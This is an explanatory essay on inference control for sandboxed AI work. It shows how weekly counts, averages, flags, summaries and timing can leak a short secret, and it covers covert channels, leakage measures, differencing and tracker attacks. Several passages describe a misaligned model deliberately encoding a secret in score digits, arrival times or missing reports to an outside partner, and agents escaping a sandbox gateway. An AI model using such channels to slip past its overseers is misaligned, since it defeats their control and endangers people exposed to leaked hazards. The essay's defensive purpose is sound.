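# Inference Control for Sandboxed AI Work: What Summaries, Aggregates and Redacted Outputs Can Leak

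## What a sandbox boundary does and does not promise

Inference control is the practice of limiting what people can deduce from released information. Statistical offices have practised it for decades, because a published table can reveal facts about a person even if no outsider has seen their census form. AI developers and governments have the same problem when they run AI systems on dangerous or secret material. They put the work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and release only summaries, statistics or redacted reports. The sandbox controls who can open the material, but not how much readers can deduce from what is released.

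### What a sandbox isolates

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a restricted environment that keeps possibly malicious software away from every system resource it isn't authorised to use. AI agents, which carry out tasks by writing and running code, are hard to confine this way because testers cannot easily predict which tools an agent will need. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released software for confining agents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping into the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can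 reach, including the internet.

In AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox, and only the actions it requests take place inside. Work on secret material needs a wider boundary that includes the model, because a model that has read the secret is as sensitive as the files. In this wider sense, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment that connects to the outside only through approved channels. The three axes determine which channels exist, but they don't limit what a reader can infer from the material that comes through.

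### Why overseers see only part of the work

An overseer is a person or body that is responsible for sandboxed work but sees only the sandbox's derived outputs. A derived output is anything computed from the sandbox's contents and then released, such as a count, a score, a yes/no answer, a summary or a redacted text.

Overseers could in principle read everything, but some of it is hazardous content, information that could enable serious harm if it reached the wrong reader. Each overseer with full access is another person who could misuse it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the recursive oversight problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They also describe the copy problem: once someone has a copy of a piece of information, usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on, and the original holder cannot call it back.

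Sometimes neither party is allowed to show the other its material. The US National Nuclear Security Administration and the AI company Anthropic faced this problem when they built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations on nuclear topics into harmful and benign. The agency had to protect classified facts, and the company had to protect its users' conversations. As Anthropic describes the arrangement, the agency supplied a list of risk indicators written at a classification level that allowed sharing. The company then generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent back the results, and the agency confirmed that the scores matched the right labels. On those prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that merely discussed news from the Middle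 East. The artificial prompts let both parties keep their material private, but they tested the classifier less well because they were tidier than real conversations.

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most capable AI models, requires some derived outputs and permits others. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they keep the unredacted text for five years. From January 2027, the office must report to the state legislature each year, in "anonymized and aggregated" form, on the serious incidents it has reviewed, drawing on companies' reports about their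 own internal events.

Outside assessors see information that their published reports may leave out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received non-public information from four AI companies about their most capable internal systems. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information before publication. METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

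### Two different failures

A sandbox can fail because the program breaks out. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how, in 2026, agents inside OpenAI's systems reached the open internet through unknown flaws in the one network gateway they had permission to use. The remedy for this kind of failure is to engineer the boundary better.

The other failure can happen even when the sandbox boundary has no flaw. The program stays inside, and the approved channel carries only the kind of output its designers approved, but that output reveals too much. Inference control addresses this failure, which computer scientists have known about for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Even if the customer's system blocks all unauthorised access, the program can still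 pass the data to the program's owner, for instance by encoding it in the bill, which the owner has every right to receive. Lampson thought that a strict format could cut the leak through the bill to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures. He also considered total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, and found it "quite impractical".

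Lampson observed that a program that works badly leaves wrong results, which the customer can produce as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. The same is true, perhaps more so, of inference from reports, because the reader breaks no rule, touches no system, and makes the deduction somewhere the sandbox's operators cannot monitor.

### Input privacy and output privacy

Trask and colleagues use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people use information for an agreed purpose without allowing other uses. They distinguish two protections that are easily confused. Input privacy means that someone can process or carry information without being able to see it. Output privacy means that the person who receives the result cannot infer further facts about the data behind it. In their example of a posted letter, the envelope gives input privacy because the postal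 service moves the letter without reading it. The envelope does not limit what the recipient learns from the letter, so the writer has to leave out anything the recipient should not know.

A sandbox can provide full input privacy, so that nobody outside ever sees a raw record, and still provide no output privacy, so that nothing limits what people can infer from the results. Suppose two colleagues compute their average salary using flawless cryptography, so that neither sees the other's figure. Each can double the average and subtract their own salary to get the other's. The computation leaks nothing, but the answer reveals both salaries because it depends on both and each colleague already knows one.

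Any output that is informative about the sandbox's contents varies with those contents, so a reader who knows how it varies can infer something about them. Requiring that the output not depend on the secret at all, known as noninterference, would prevent this, but the output would then tell overseers nothing about the secret part of the work. Enforcing the sandbox boundary and limiting what outputs reveal therefore need different tools. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) considers outside researchers who examine a company's private model. Encryption and secure hardware can restrict the researchers to agreed computations, but the company needs further techniques, applied to the answers, to stop them from using those answers to reconstruct the model.

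### Ten bits

A leak's severity depends on how much the reader still had to find out, which is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. For example, a truthful answer to "Is it in the first half of the list?" gives the reader one bit.

Suppose that a sandboxed AI system screens 1,024 candidate designs, exactly one of which is dangerous. A competent outsider could draw up the same list, but every candidate would look equally likely to be the dangerous one, so the secret is which one it is. Each bit of information can halve the list, and ten halvings reduce 1,024 candidates to one, so identifying the dangerous design takes 10 bits. Computers commonly store one letter of English text in 8 bits, so the secret would fit in the space of two letters.

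The overseers never see the designs or the individual results. Every week they receive:

- a count of the designs screened so far;
- the average of the danger scores that the system has given those designs;
- a flag that reads "yes" if the dangerous design is among them and "no" otherwise;
- a one-paragraph summary of the work.

This is a modest report. Most people responsible for such a project would probably want more.

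### Four routes for a leak

A reader can learn more by combining outputs. Suppose that one week the count rises from 320 to 384 and the flag changes from "no" to "yes". Neither output alone shows which design is dangerous, but together they place it among the 64 that the system screened that week. A reader who knows the screening order has cut the candidates from 1,024 to 64, which is four halvings and leaves 6 of the 10 bits unknown. The adversary here is the reader, and everyone inside the sandbox may be honest. That reader may be an overseer or a stranger who obtains the overseers' files. California's SB 53 addresses the second possibility by restricting the summaries of internal-use risk to staff with a specific need to know and exempting them from the state's public records law.

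**The summariser is careless.** The person or model writing the weekly paragraph knows the secret and wants to be helpful. The writer mentions in passing that the dangerous design has an unusual feature. Only eight candidates on the list have that feature, so the remark reveals 7 bits. The writer means no harm and has no accomplice. The adversary is again a reader, but one who needs little skill, because they only have to check the list, not compare reports or do arithmetic.

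**The program signals on purpose.** The system shades its scores slightly so that the last few digits of the average encode the number of the dangerous design. Such a misuse of permitted behaviour is called a covert channel, and Lampson's bill is an early example. The adversary here is inside the sandbox and has a partner outside who knows how to read the signal. It may be a program that someone has tampered with, or a model that training has left with aims its developers did not intend. Even entirely trustworthy overseers can deliver the message, for instance by forwarding the weekly report to the partner. Checking whether an output looks innocent works tolerably well against carelessness, but it fails here because the program can choose an output that looks innocent.

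**The hazard is short enough to rebuild from a hint.** Suppose the reader is an adversary with expertise and resources who can privately test 32 candidate designs. An output that narrows the field from 1,024 designs to 32 is then as useful to this reader as the name of the design, so leaking 5 bits is enough instead of 10. The summariser may have been careful and the program may not have been malicious. How much needs to leak depends on the reader's prior knowledge, which is everything the reader knows, or can look up or compute, before seeing the output. Inspecting the output alone will not reveal that knowledge.

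A recent announcement shows how developers handle this last risk in a real case. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which the two companies' researchers had found while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the details to the US government. In the few paragraphs they released to the public, they said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both facts help people decide what to do, but they also narrow the search for anyone trying to find the weaknesses independently. The companies withheld their methods and their "exact discovery timelines". They did not explain why dates should be sensitive, but a date can indicate which model did the work and how long the search took,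 and a rival could use either.

Leaks from different routes can combine. If a careless phrase leaked 3 bits on top of the 4 from the count and the flag, and applied evenly across the week's batch, it would leave eight candidates, well under the 32 that the expert can test.

### Why overseers cannot do with nothing

Releasing no output would close all four routes, but the overseers could not then tell whether the screening had been done carefully, botched, or never run. Trask and colleagues describe a more general tension between privacy and verification, which arises because people need some information to trust what they receive.

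METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic report shows that an overseer with full access can find problems that the report's conclusion alone would not reveal. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted version of the report, which assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. They agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, they found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened some of the results.

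A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can provide such a proof for every computation whose correctness depends on an outside source, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. When sandboxed work depends on such sources, overseers therefore cannot count on a proof attached to each weekly report to let them check everything and see nothing more. In the paper's simplified example, a secret molecule must pass a series of tests. Anyone who wants to confirm a test result independently has to submit the molecule's structure to the laboratory, and so has to know it. The impossibility holds even if the checker may take far longer than the original computation, and even if secrecy is weakened to let the checker learn part of the secret but not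 all of it.

The same paper gives a way around this problem. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the prover can show in zero knowledge that properly signed results support the claim, and the checker never has to question the laboratory. This requires trusting the laboratory, which sees every question and must sign only genuine answers. For the 1,024 designs, this could assure the overseers that the weekly flag is correct, but the flag would reveal just as much. A reader who learns that the dangerous design is among the first 384 narrows the search by the same amount whether or not the flag comes with a proof.

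## How many bits an output can carry, by accident or on purpose

A project that wants to limit what its weekly reports leak needs a way to measure it. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that studies such leaks, have used two main measures. The older one is how much an output reduces a reader's uncertainty about the secret on average. The newer one is how much it raises the reader's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The two measures can rank the same pair of reports in opposite orders.

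### Average uncertainty and the single guess

The older measure comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum, over all possible secrets, of each secret's probability times the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. For 1,024 equally likely designs, the entropy is 10 bits. Mutual information is the entropy before the reader sees the output minus the average entropy afterwards.

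Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that this average is a poor measure of the risk of someone guessing the secret on the first try. His argument also applies to the 1,024 designs. Suppose one sandbox releases a "lucky-dip" report, which names the dangerous design if it is among the first 128 on the list and otherwise reads "no comment". A second sandbox releases a "quarter" report, which always gives the quarter of the list containing the dangerous design.

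| | Lucky-dip report | Quarter report |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 129 | 4 |
| Mutual information | 1.4 bits | 2 bits |
| Reader's chance of guessing right | 12.6% | 0.4% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 7.0 bits | 2 bits |

The quarter report leaks more when measured by mutual information. But its reader still faces 256 candidates, while the reader of the lucky-dip report learns the whole secret one time in eight. In Smith's original example, the secret can be any length. The program reveals all of it one time in eight, yet about seven-eighths of it counts as safe by mutual information.

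Smith proposed directly measuring the reader's chance of guessing the secret in one try. This chance, called the secret's vulnerability, is the probability of its most likely value. Min-entropy leakage, the last row of the table, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the average vulnerability after the output to the vulnerability before it. The lucky-dip report raises the chance from 1/1,024 to 129/1,024, a factor of 129, or about 7 bits.

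One number cannot capture every threat, as Smith acknowledged. A report that always narrowed the list to eight candidates would leak 7 bits, the same as the lucky-dip report, but it would be the worse leak if the reader had several guesses. The expert from the running example, who can privately test 32 designs, would always find the dangerous one among eight candidates, but would find it about 16% of the time from the lucky-dip report. The lucky-dip report might be worse if a wrong guess set off an alarm, because its reader would know when the answer was certain and could wait until then to guess.

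### Counting the possible outputs

Min-entropy leakage has a simple upper limit: an output with N possible values multiplies the reader's chance of guessing right by at most N. The proof takes a few lines. Call the secret x and the output y. A reader who sees y does best to name the x for which P(x) × P(y given x) is largest. Adding up those largest values, one for each possible output, gives the reader's overall chance of success:

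V(after) = the sum, over every y, of the largest P(x) × P(y given x)

No probability exceeds 1, so each term in the sum is at most the largest P(x), which is V(before). The sum has N terms. Therefore:

V(after) ≤ N × V(before), and the leakage is at most log2(N) bits

The proof does not depend on how the program picks its output, so the limit holds for honest, random and malicious programs. It also holds regardless of what the reader already knew or how much computing power they have.

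*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) sets out a general version of the limit that covers more than single guesses. The reader earns a payoff between 0 and 1, for instance for finding the secret within several tries, and an output with N possible values multiplies the expected payoff by at most N. The expert with 32 tests starts with a 1 in 32 chance of success, so an output with 32 possible values, or 5 bits, can be enough to make success certain. The limit also covers secrets that are only correlated with the sandbox's contents, such as which laboratory first proposed the dangerous design.

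A yes/no flag has two values, so it can raise a reader's chance of guessing the dangerous design from 1/1,024 to at most 2/1,024. Two very different flags reach that limit. One reports whether the design is in the first half of the list, which always leaves 512 candidates. The other reports whether it is design number 7. The answer is "no" 1,023 times out of 1,024, which rules out a single candidate, but the rare "yes" identifies the design. Averaged over both answers, the reader's chance is again 2/1,024. The limit applies only to this average, so a project that relies on it should allow for a reader getting a lucky answer.

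The mutual information is 1 bit for the first flag and about 0.011 bits for the second. The low figure is reassuring only if the reader considers all 1,024 designs equally likely. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) makes the same point with a program that checks a 64-bit password. If the password is random, the check leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the reader's prior knowledge makes "right" and "wrong" equally likely, the same check leaks a full bit. A reader who has already narrowed the designs to number 7 and one other needs only the second flag to identify the design.

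### A year of weekly flags

The number of possible patterns multiplies as outputs accumulate. Two flags have four possible patterns and ten flags have 1,024, one for each design. Ten flags can therefore identify the dangerous design with certainty if each one halves the remaining candidates. A year of weekly flags has 2⁵² possible patterns, far more than are needed to identify one design among 1,024.

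The actual flag in the running example carries much less information. It records whether the dangerous design is among those screened so far, so once it reads "yes" it stays at "yes". Over 52 weeks it can follow only 53 patterns, because it changes in one of those weeks or never, so it carries at most 5.7 bits for the whole year. Smith drew the same contrast between guessing a password and searching a sorted list. A wrong password rules out one possibility, so k guesses distinguish at most k + 1 cases, while k well-chosen comparisons in a sorted list distinguish 2ᵏ. Yet he found that a single test of either kind leaks 1 bit, and he took this as a warning about judging releases one at a time.

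Mestel proved that the contrast holds for all systems with a finite number of internal states and no randomness. The total information that can flow through such a system grows either in proportion to the number of steps or with its logarithm, and an efficient algorithm can tell which. He calls the first case "dangerous" and the second "safe". Even a safe system can leak a short secret. A flag that can change only once carries 5 bits after 31 weeks, which can be enough for the expert.

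The project's schedule also affects how much the flag leaks. At 64 designs a week, the screening takes 16 weeks. At 20 a week, it takes 52 weeks, but the change in the flag leaves at most 20 candidates instead of 64, few enough for the expert to test them all. The slower project leaks more because each flag covers a smaller batch. If that project reported the flag every four weeks, each batch would grow to 80 designs.

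These figures assume that the reporting program does what its owners think it does, which they can check if it is ordinary software. *Source-level reasoning* (2024), which builds on Smith's approach, gives proof rules for calculating from a program's source code how much it will help an attacker. A language model has no source code of that kind to analyse, so Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as an adversary and limits it from outside. The method lets through only a fixed list of D values and replaces anything else with a refusal. This caps the leak at log2(D + 1) bits per output.

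### Signalling on purpose

A program built or trained to signal can use every output that the format permits, while an honest program uses only those that its calculation produces. Suppose the average danger score in the weekly report runs from 0 to 10 with two decimal places, which gives 1,001 possible values, or 9.97 bits. An honestly calculated average depends only slightly on which design is dangerous, but a dishonest program could set the score to tell a partner outside which design it is, with a 98% chance of success, in one week.

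The capacity of an output channel is the largest number of bits it can carry, whoever chooses the message. For a program without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Capacity is the right quantity to limit when nobody can vouch for the program, which is the situation Lampson described in 1973.

Lampson sorted the ways a confined program can leak data into three groups. The program can leave data in storage that an outsider later reads. It can misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill. Or it can use something not intended for communication, such as its effect on the speed of the computer it shares with others. He called only this last group "covert", though the word now commonly has a wider meaning. Such a signal may be faint and mixed with the effects of other programs, but Lampson noted that suitable coding can still get it through reliably as long as the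 effect isn't zero.

Later researchers divided covert channels by what the receiver observes. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define a storage channel as one in which the responses differ but all take the same time, and a timing channel as one in which the response is always the same but arrives at different times. The weekly report's danger score is a potential storage channel, and its arrival time is a potential timing channel. If the report may arrive at any minute of an eight-hour working day, it has 480 possible arrival times, so its timing can carry up to 8.9 bits.

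Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that these signatures could carry hidden information, and identifying one silo in 1,000 takes just under 10 bits. Some details are uncertain. ScienceBlogs (2018) passes on a reader's suspicion that Simmons confused the Minuteman with the MX, another American missile, but the problem with the signatures would be the same for either missile.

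Experiments have shown that AI models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Inspecting the outputs is a weak defence against any of this. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) recommends keeping records that can reveal the use of a covert channel, but acknowledges that auditors generally cannot discover what has leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. They also cannot tell real information from noise just by looking at the records.

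### Why a low rate does not protect a short secret

For decades, security engineers judged a covert channel mainly by its speed. Under the US Defense Department thresholds repeated in the 1993 guide, developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less, and audit any that still exceed 0.1. The recommended policy for channels below 0.1 bits per second is "don't care". According to the guide, no specific policy justifies these numbers.

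Two cases in the guide show why a single limit on leak rate cannot suit every secret. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel that leaks 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds per image, so an hour of leaking would expose less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect the leak. The guide considers that rate tolerable. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for about eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes, and a thief can use it for the rest of the eight hours. For this system, the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before all of it has leaked.

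The dangerous design's number is shorter than the key and never expires. The next table shows how long each secret takes to leak at various rates, with a terabyte of data for comparison. A terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is a plausible size for the weights of a large AI model, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy.

| Rate of leak | 10-bit design number | 64-bit key | 1 terabyte of weights |
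|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits per second | 0.001 seconds | 0.006 seconds | 25 years |
| 1 bit per second | 10 seconds | 64 seconds | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | 100 seconds | 11 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 0.002 bits per second | 83 minutes | 9 hours | 127 million years |
| 1 bit per week | 10 weeks | 64 weeks | 150 billion years |

A rate limit is an excellent defence for model weights. Anthropic lists limits on outbound bandwidth among the security measures it introduced in May 2025 to protect its weights. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering reproduces, the company argues that the weights are so large that, with a low enough limit, a thief would have great difficulty getting them out before someone noticed, even after otherwise taking over much of the company's systems.

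The same defence does almost nothing to protect the design number. The last row of the table describes a single yes/no flag in a weekly report. Its rate is about 60,000 times lower than the threshold below which the guide no longer treats a leak as a concern, yet it can reveal the whole number in ten weeks.

Moskowitz and Kang gave two examples of channels that have zero capacity but can still deliver a message without error. A channel's capacity is usually defined as the rate it can sustain in the long run. In the first example, the first bit takes 1 tick of a clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the time keeps doubling. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the rate falls towards zero as the message grows, and the capacity is exactly zero. But a 4-bit message still gets through in 15 ticks. The 10-bit design number would take 1,023 ticks, or about 17 hours if a tick is a minute.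 The second channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that, so its capacity is also zero.

Their remedy is the small message criterion, which supplements capacity. Capacity measures a rate, whereas the criterion covers the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to leak, and its fidelity, or how accurately it arrives. The people responsible for a system decide which combinations of the three they will tolerate. Fidelity matters because a garbled message may or may not be harmless. An expert who can test 32 designs needs only five of the ten bits to be right, provided the expert knows which five. The criterion can be stricter for more sensitive secrets. Moskowitz and Kang leave the choice of values to whoever understands the threat.

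NIST's current catalogue of security controls, as CSF Tools' *SC-31* presents it, still includes a control that calls for analysing possible covert channels and estimating their maximum bandwidth. None of the catalogue's standard packages includes this control, not even the one for high-impact systems, so organisations must choose to add it.

### Fixed formats and canonical wording

If a slow channel is no protection, the alternative is to reduce the number of different messages the sandbox can ever send. Lampson suggested a principle he called masking, under which the customer decides in advance what the program may put into each channel. He compared it to a purchase order, in which the buyer states the price and the seller can only accept or refuse.

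Masking can work for the weekly count. If the overseers schedule 64 designs a week, they know the count before it arrives, so it carries no information. But the program may fall behind schedule, and a count that differs from the plan is then an extra possible output. Masking cannot work for the flag, because the overseers want it for information they don't already have.

A fixed format limits the outputs that masking cannot remove. Rounding the average danger score to a whole number cuts its possible values from 1,001 to 11. Together with the flag, that makes 22 possible reports a week, or 4.5 bits, down from 11 bits with two decimal places. However, a dishonest program could still send the design number in three weeks, since three reports have 10,648 possible combinations. Rounding also prevents the overseers from seeing the average drift from 3.1 to 3.4, which might have been the first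 sign of a problem with the screening.

A count of an output's possible values should include refusals and errors. Millen (1987) pointed out that error messages denying access to a file are themselves a source of information. A report format with 22 regular values and four kinds of error message therefore has 26 values. The length of a message can also be a signal, as a research note from Australia's DST Group observes, so a fixed format needs a fixed length.

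The one-paragraph summary is the hardest part to limit. A writer can phrase the same finding in many ways, and a dishonest writer's choice among them can carry a message. Canonical wording removes that choice by prescribing one sentence for each finding and one order for the sentences. The writer can still choose which findings to report. A menu of 40 approved sentences, of which three appear each week, allows 9,880 possible summaries, or 13.3 bits, which is already more than the secret contains. A menu of 16 complete summaries would limit the choice to 4 bits, but such a short menu has no sentence for unexpected findings, which may be what the overseers most need to hear about. If the summary is written freely, the number of possible paragraphs is too large to give a useful limit, so how much it leaks in practice has to be measured.

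### Fixed release times and missing reports

Closing timing channels historically required the most overhead. Steven Lipner's 1975 paper on Lampson's problem concluded, according to Purdue University lecture slides, that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the remaining ones brings "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, but doubted that this would suffice, because users also have a sense of time outside the computer.

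Engineers later found ways to blur the clock with less loss of performance. The 1993 guide describes "fuzzy time", which makes the relation between the clock a program sees and real time random. It slowed one system by only 5–6%. The guide also describes adding decoy programs, which can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's bandwidth. With a 75% reduction, a 10-bit secret takes four times as long to leak.

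Noise strong enough to stop a signal can make a system useless. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database in which every user with a copy of some data must approve each update. A dishonest user could send a message through a pattern of approvals and refusals. Random refusals by the other users would obscure the message, but they would also delay honest updates. With 15 users, an honest update needs about five attempts on average if each user refuses 10% of the time, and about 640 if each refuses 35% of the time.

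The timing channel is easier to close for weekly reports than for interactive computers, because nobody needs a report within milliseconds. A system outside the sandbox can hold every report until noon on Friday. If the sandbox always finishes before then, the arrival time carries no information, and the overseers wait at most a few extra days. They may need a separate alarm for emergencies, but an alarm that can sound at any hour reopens the timing channel, so the total bit count has to include the number of possible alarm times.

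Even on a fixed schedule, a report may not arrive. The sandbox may have crashed, or the program may have withheld the report deliberately, and the overseers cannot tell which. Sending a standard notice instead doesn't help, because the notice also reveals that the report is missing. If reports can go missing without consequence, each week's report or its absence can carry one bit, and ten weeks are enough to identify the design.

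The overseers can limit this by halting the project at the first missing report until someone has investigated. In a year of 52 weekly reports, the first missing report can then come in any of 52 weeks or never, which gives 53 patterns, or 5.7 bits. If the overseers instead forgive one missing report and halt the project at the second, the number of patterns rises to 1,379, or 10.4 bits, which is again enough for the dishonest program to send the whole secret. However, the stricter rule also means that a single accidental crash stops the work.

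### An account of bits for each recipient

Small leaks add up, so someone has to track the total. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026), a paper from a company that sells software for AI agents, describes software that does this. It keeps a balance of bits for each destination to which an agent sends messages. Each suspicious message reduces the balance in proportion to the hidden information it might carry, and the balance refills at a set rate. When the balance runs out, the software delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

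A leakage budget that refills is a rate limit. It suits a large secret, such as a customer database, but fails for a small one for the reasons that Moskowitz and Kang gave. The budget for the design number must never refill while the secret still matters. Each message should also reduce the budget according to how many values its format permits, whether or not the message looks suspicious.

The expert who can test 32 designs has a 3.1% chance of finding the dangerous one before seeing any report. A lifetime allowance of 1 bit raises that chance to at most 6.3%, 4 bits raise it to at most 50%, and 5 bits can make it certain. One weekly report in the reduced format, with its flag and rounded average, uses 4.5 bits and could raise the chance to 69%. To keep it below 10%, the project can release only one yes/no answer over its lifetime.

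These are worst-case figures, and a program that reports the same 22 values but isn't designed to leak data will usually leak much less. A project that trusts its reporting software, or has examined the code, can count only what the software actually reveals toward its leakage limit, and so issue more reports before reaching it. A project that relies on an AI model to write its reports has less reason for that trust, so it must either issue very few reports or accept a risk that it can state but can't rule out.

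Keeping a separate account for each recipient also works only if the recipients don't share what they receive. Three overseers with 2 bits each can pool their reports and hold 6 bits, and a thief who copies all three sets of files can get the same 6. If every overseer receives an identical report, pooling adds nothing, and the project can keep one account for the whole secret. However, the project then can't show more to the people it trusts most.

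## How counts and averages give back single records

Two averages can together reveal a single record exactly, even though each alone usually reveals little about it. Suppose a sandbox reports that 20 test runs scored 4.0 on average. A later report leaves out one faulty run and gives an average of 3.8 for the other 19. The 20 runs total 80 points and the 19 runs total 72.2, so the omitted run scored 7.8. Statisticians call this differencing.

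Rounding the averages makes the recovered score less precise. If the sandbox had rounded both to one decimal place, the missing score could be anywhere from 5.85 to 9.75. This range widens as the groups grow, so rounding protects a run among thousands much better than a run among 20.

The same subtraction works on the weekly report on the 1,024 designs, because it gives a running count and a running average. If the count rises from 320 to 384 while the average rises from 3.10 to 3.20, the 64 new designs averaged about 3.7. Anyone who keeps two consecutive reports can calculate the average for the batch added between them, even though the project never decided to publish batch averages.

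### Minimum sizes and dominant contributors

The obvious remedy is to withhold statistics about very small groups. *Inference Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the "rule of three", under which a database returns a result only if it draws on at least three people's data. A minimum of two would be too low, as the example of the two colleagues' average salary showed.

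A minimum group size does not stop differencing, since groups of 20 and 19 both pass. When Anderson wrote the book's first edition, his laboratory had only one female full professor. Someone could have worked out her salary by asking two permitted questions, one about the average salary of all professors and one about the average for the men. A database with n records and a minimum of k should therefore also refuse any question about more than n − k records, because the reader can subtract the answer from the overall total to learn about the fewer than k records left out.

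A total can also reveal one member's figure when that member contributes most of it, even if the group is large enough to publish. Suppose three AI companies report 100 safety incidents between them: 90, 8 and 2. The company with 8 can subtract its own and estimate the largest company's figure as 92, only two too high. California's yearly report on AI incidents could have this problem, because the law covers only large developers. Statistical offices handle it with a dominance rule. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) describes the US Census Bureau's version, under which a statistic is sensitive if n or fewer contributors make up more than k% of the total. The Bureau usually keeps n and k secret.

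Withholding a sensitive figure is rarely enough, because readers can often recover it from row and column totals. In Anderson's example, a university publishes average marks for each combination of science subjects, and only two students take geology with chemistry. To hide their average, the university must also hide three others. In a table with m dimensions, hiding one cell generally means hiding 2ᵐ − 1 others, so a five-dimensional table loses 31 harmless figures for each sensitive one.

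### The tracker

Upper and lower limits on group size still fail if readers can choose their own groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how to calculate a forbidden statistic from permitted ones. A tracker is a description that matches a middling share of the records, between 2k and n − 2k of them. Call the tracker T and the small forbidden group C, and let q stand for any count or total. Then:

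q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The formula works because the first two questions together cover every record in C twice and every other record once. The last two together cover every record once, so subtracting them from the first two leaves only the records in C.

The paper's example is a fictional college with 12 employees and a minimum group size of 2, so the database answers only questions about 2 to 10 people. A reader knows that an employee named Dodd is a female professor of computer science, wants to find out her salary, and uses "men" as the tracker.

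| Permitted question | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, or female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| **First two rows minus last two** | **1** | **$15,000** |

The count is one, which confirms that Dodd is the only person who fits the description, so the total is her salary. The same tracker works for every other employee, and the reader can build it without knowing anyone's details.

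Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that one exists whenever a database has at least 4k records that fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. With 1,024 designs and a minimum group size (k) of 10, overseers would only need to be able to sort the designs into 21 classes, for instance by screening date. The paper also cites Schlörer's finding that, if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a reader can find one by guessing. Raising k above a quarter of the database rules out this kind of tracker, but a pair of descriptions used together works until k reaches a third, and a limit that high blocks most useful questions.

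These attacks matter for any project that gives overseers a dashboard with filters. Readers of a fixed weekly report have only a few figures to subtract from one another, but readers who can filter runs by model, task, date and outcome can choose which figures to compare. The software could log queries and refuse any that overlap too much with earlier ones, but Anderson says this seldom works because the checking gets harder as the log grows, often exponentially, and because two users can pool their answers.

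### Many roughly accurate answers

Differencing and trackers need exact answers, but Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that slightly wrong answers are also unsafe if there are enough of them. In their model, the database is a list of n secret bits, one per record, such as whether each of n runs failed. The reader chooses any subset of the records and asks how many of their bits are 1. The database adds an error to each answer.

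*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) restates the result. If the errors grow more slowly than the square root of n, a reader who asks about n × (log n)² random subsets can recover almost every bit. The reader uses linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many constraints at once, to look for a list of bits that fits all the answers.

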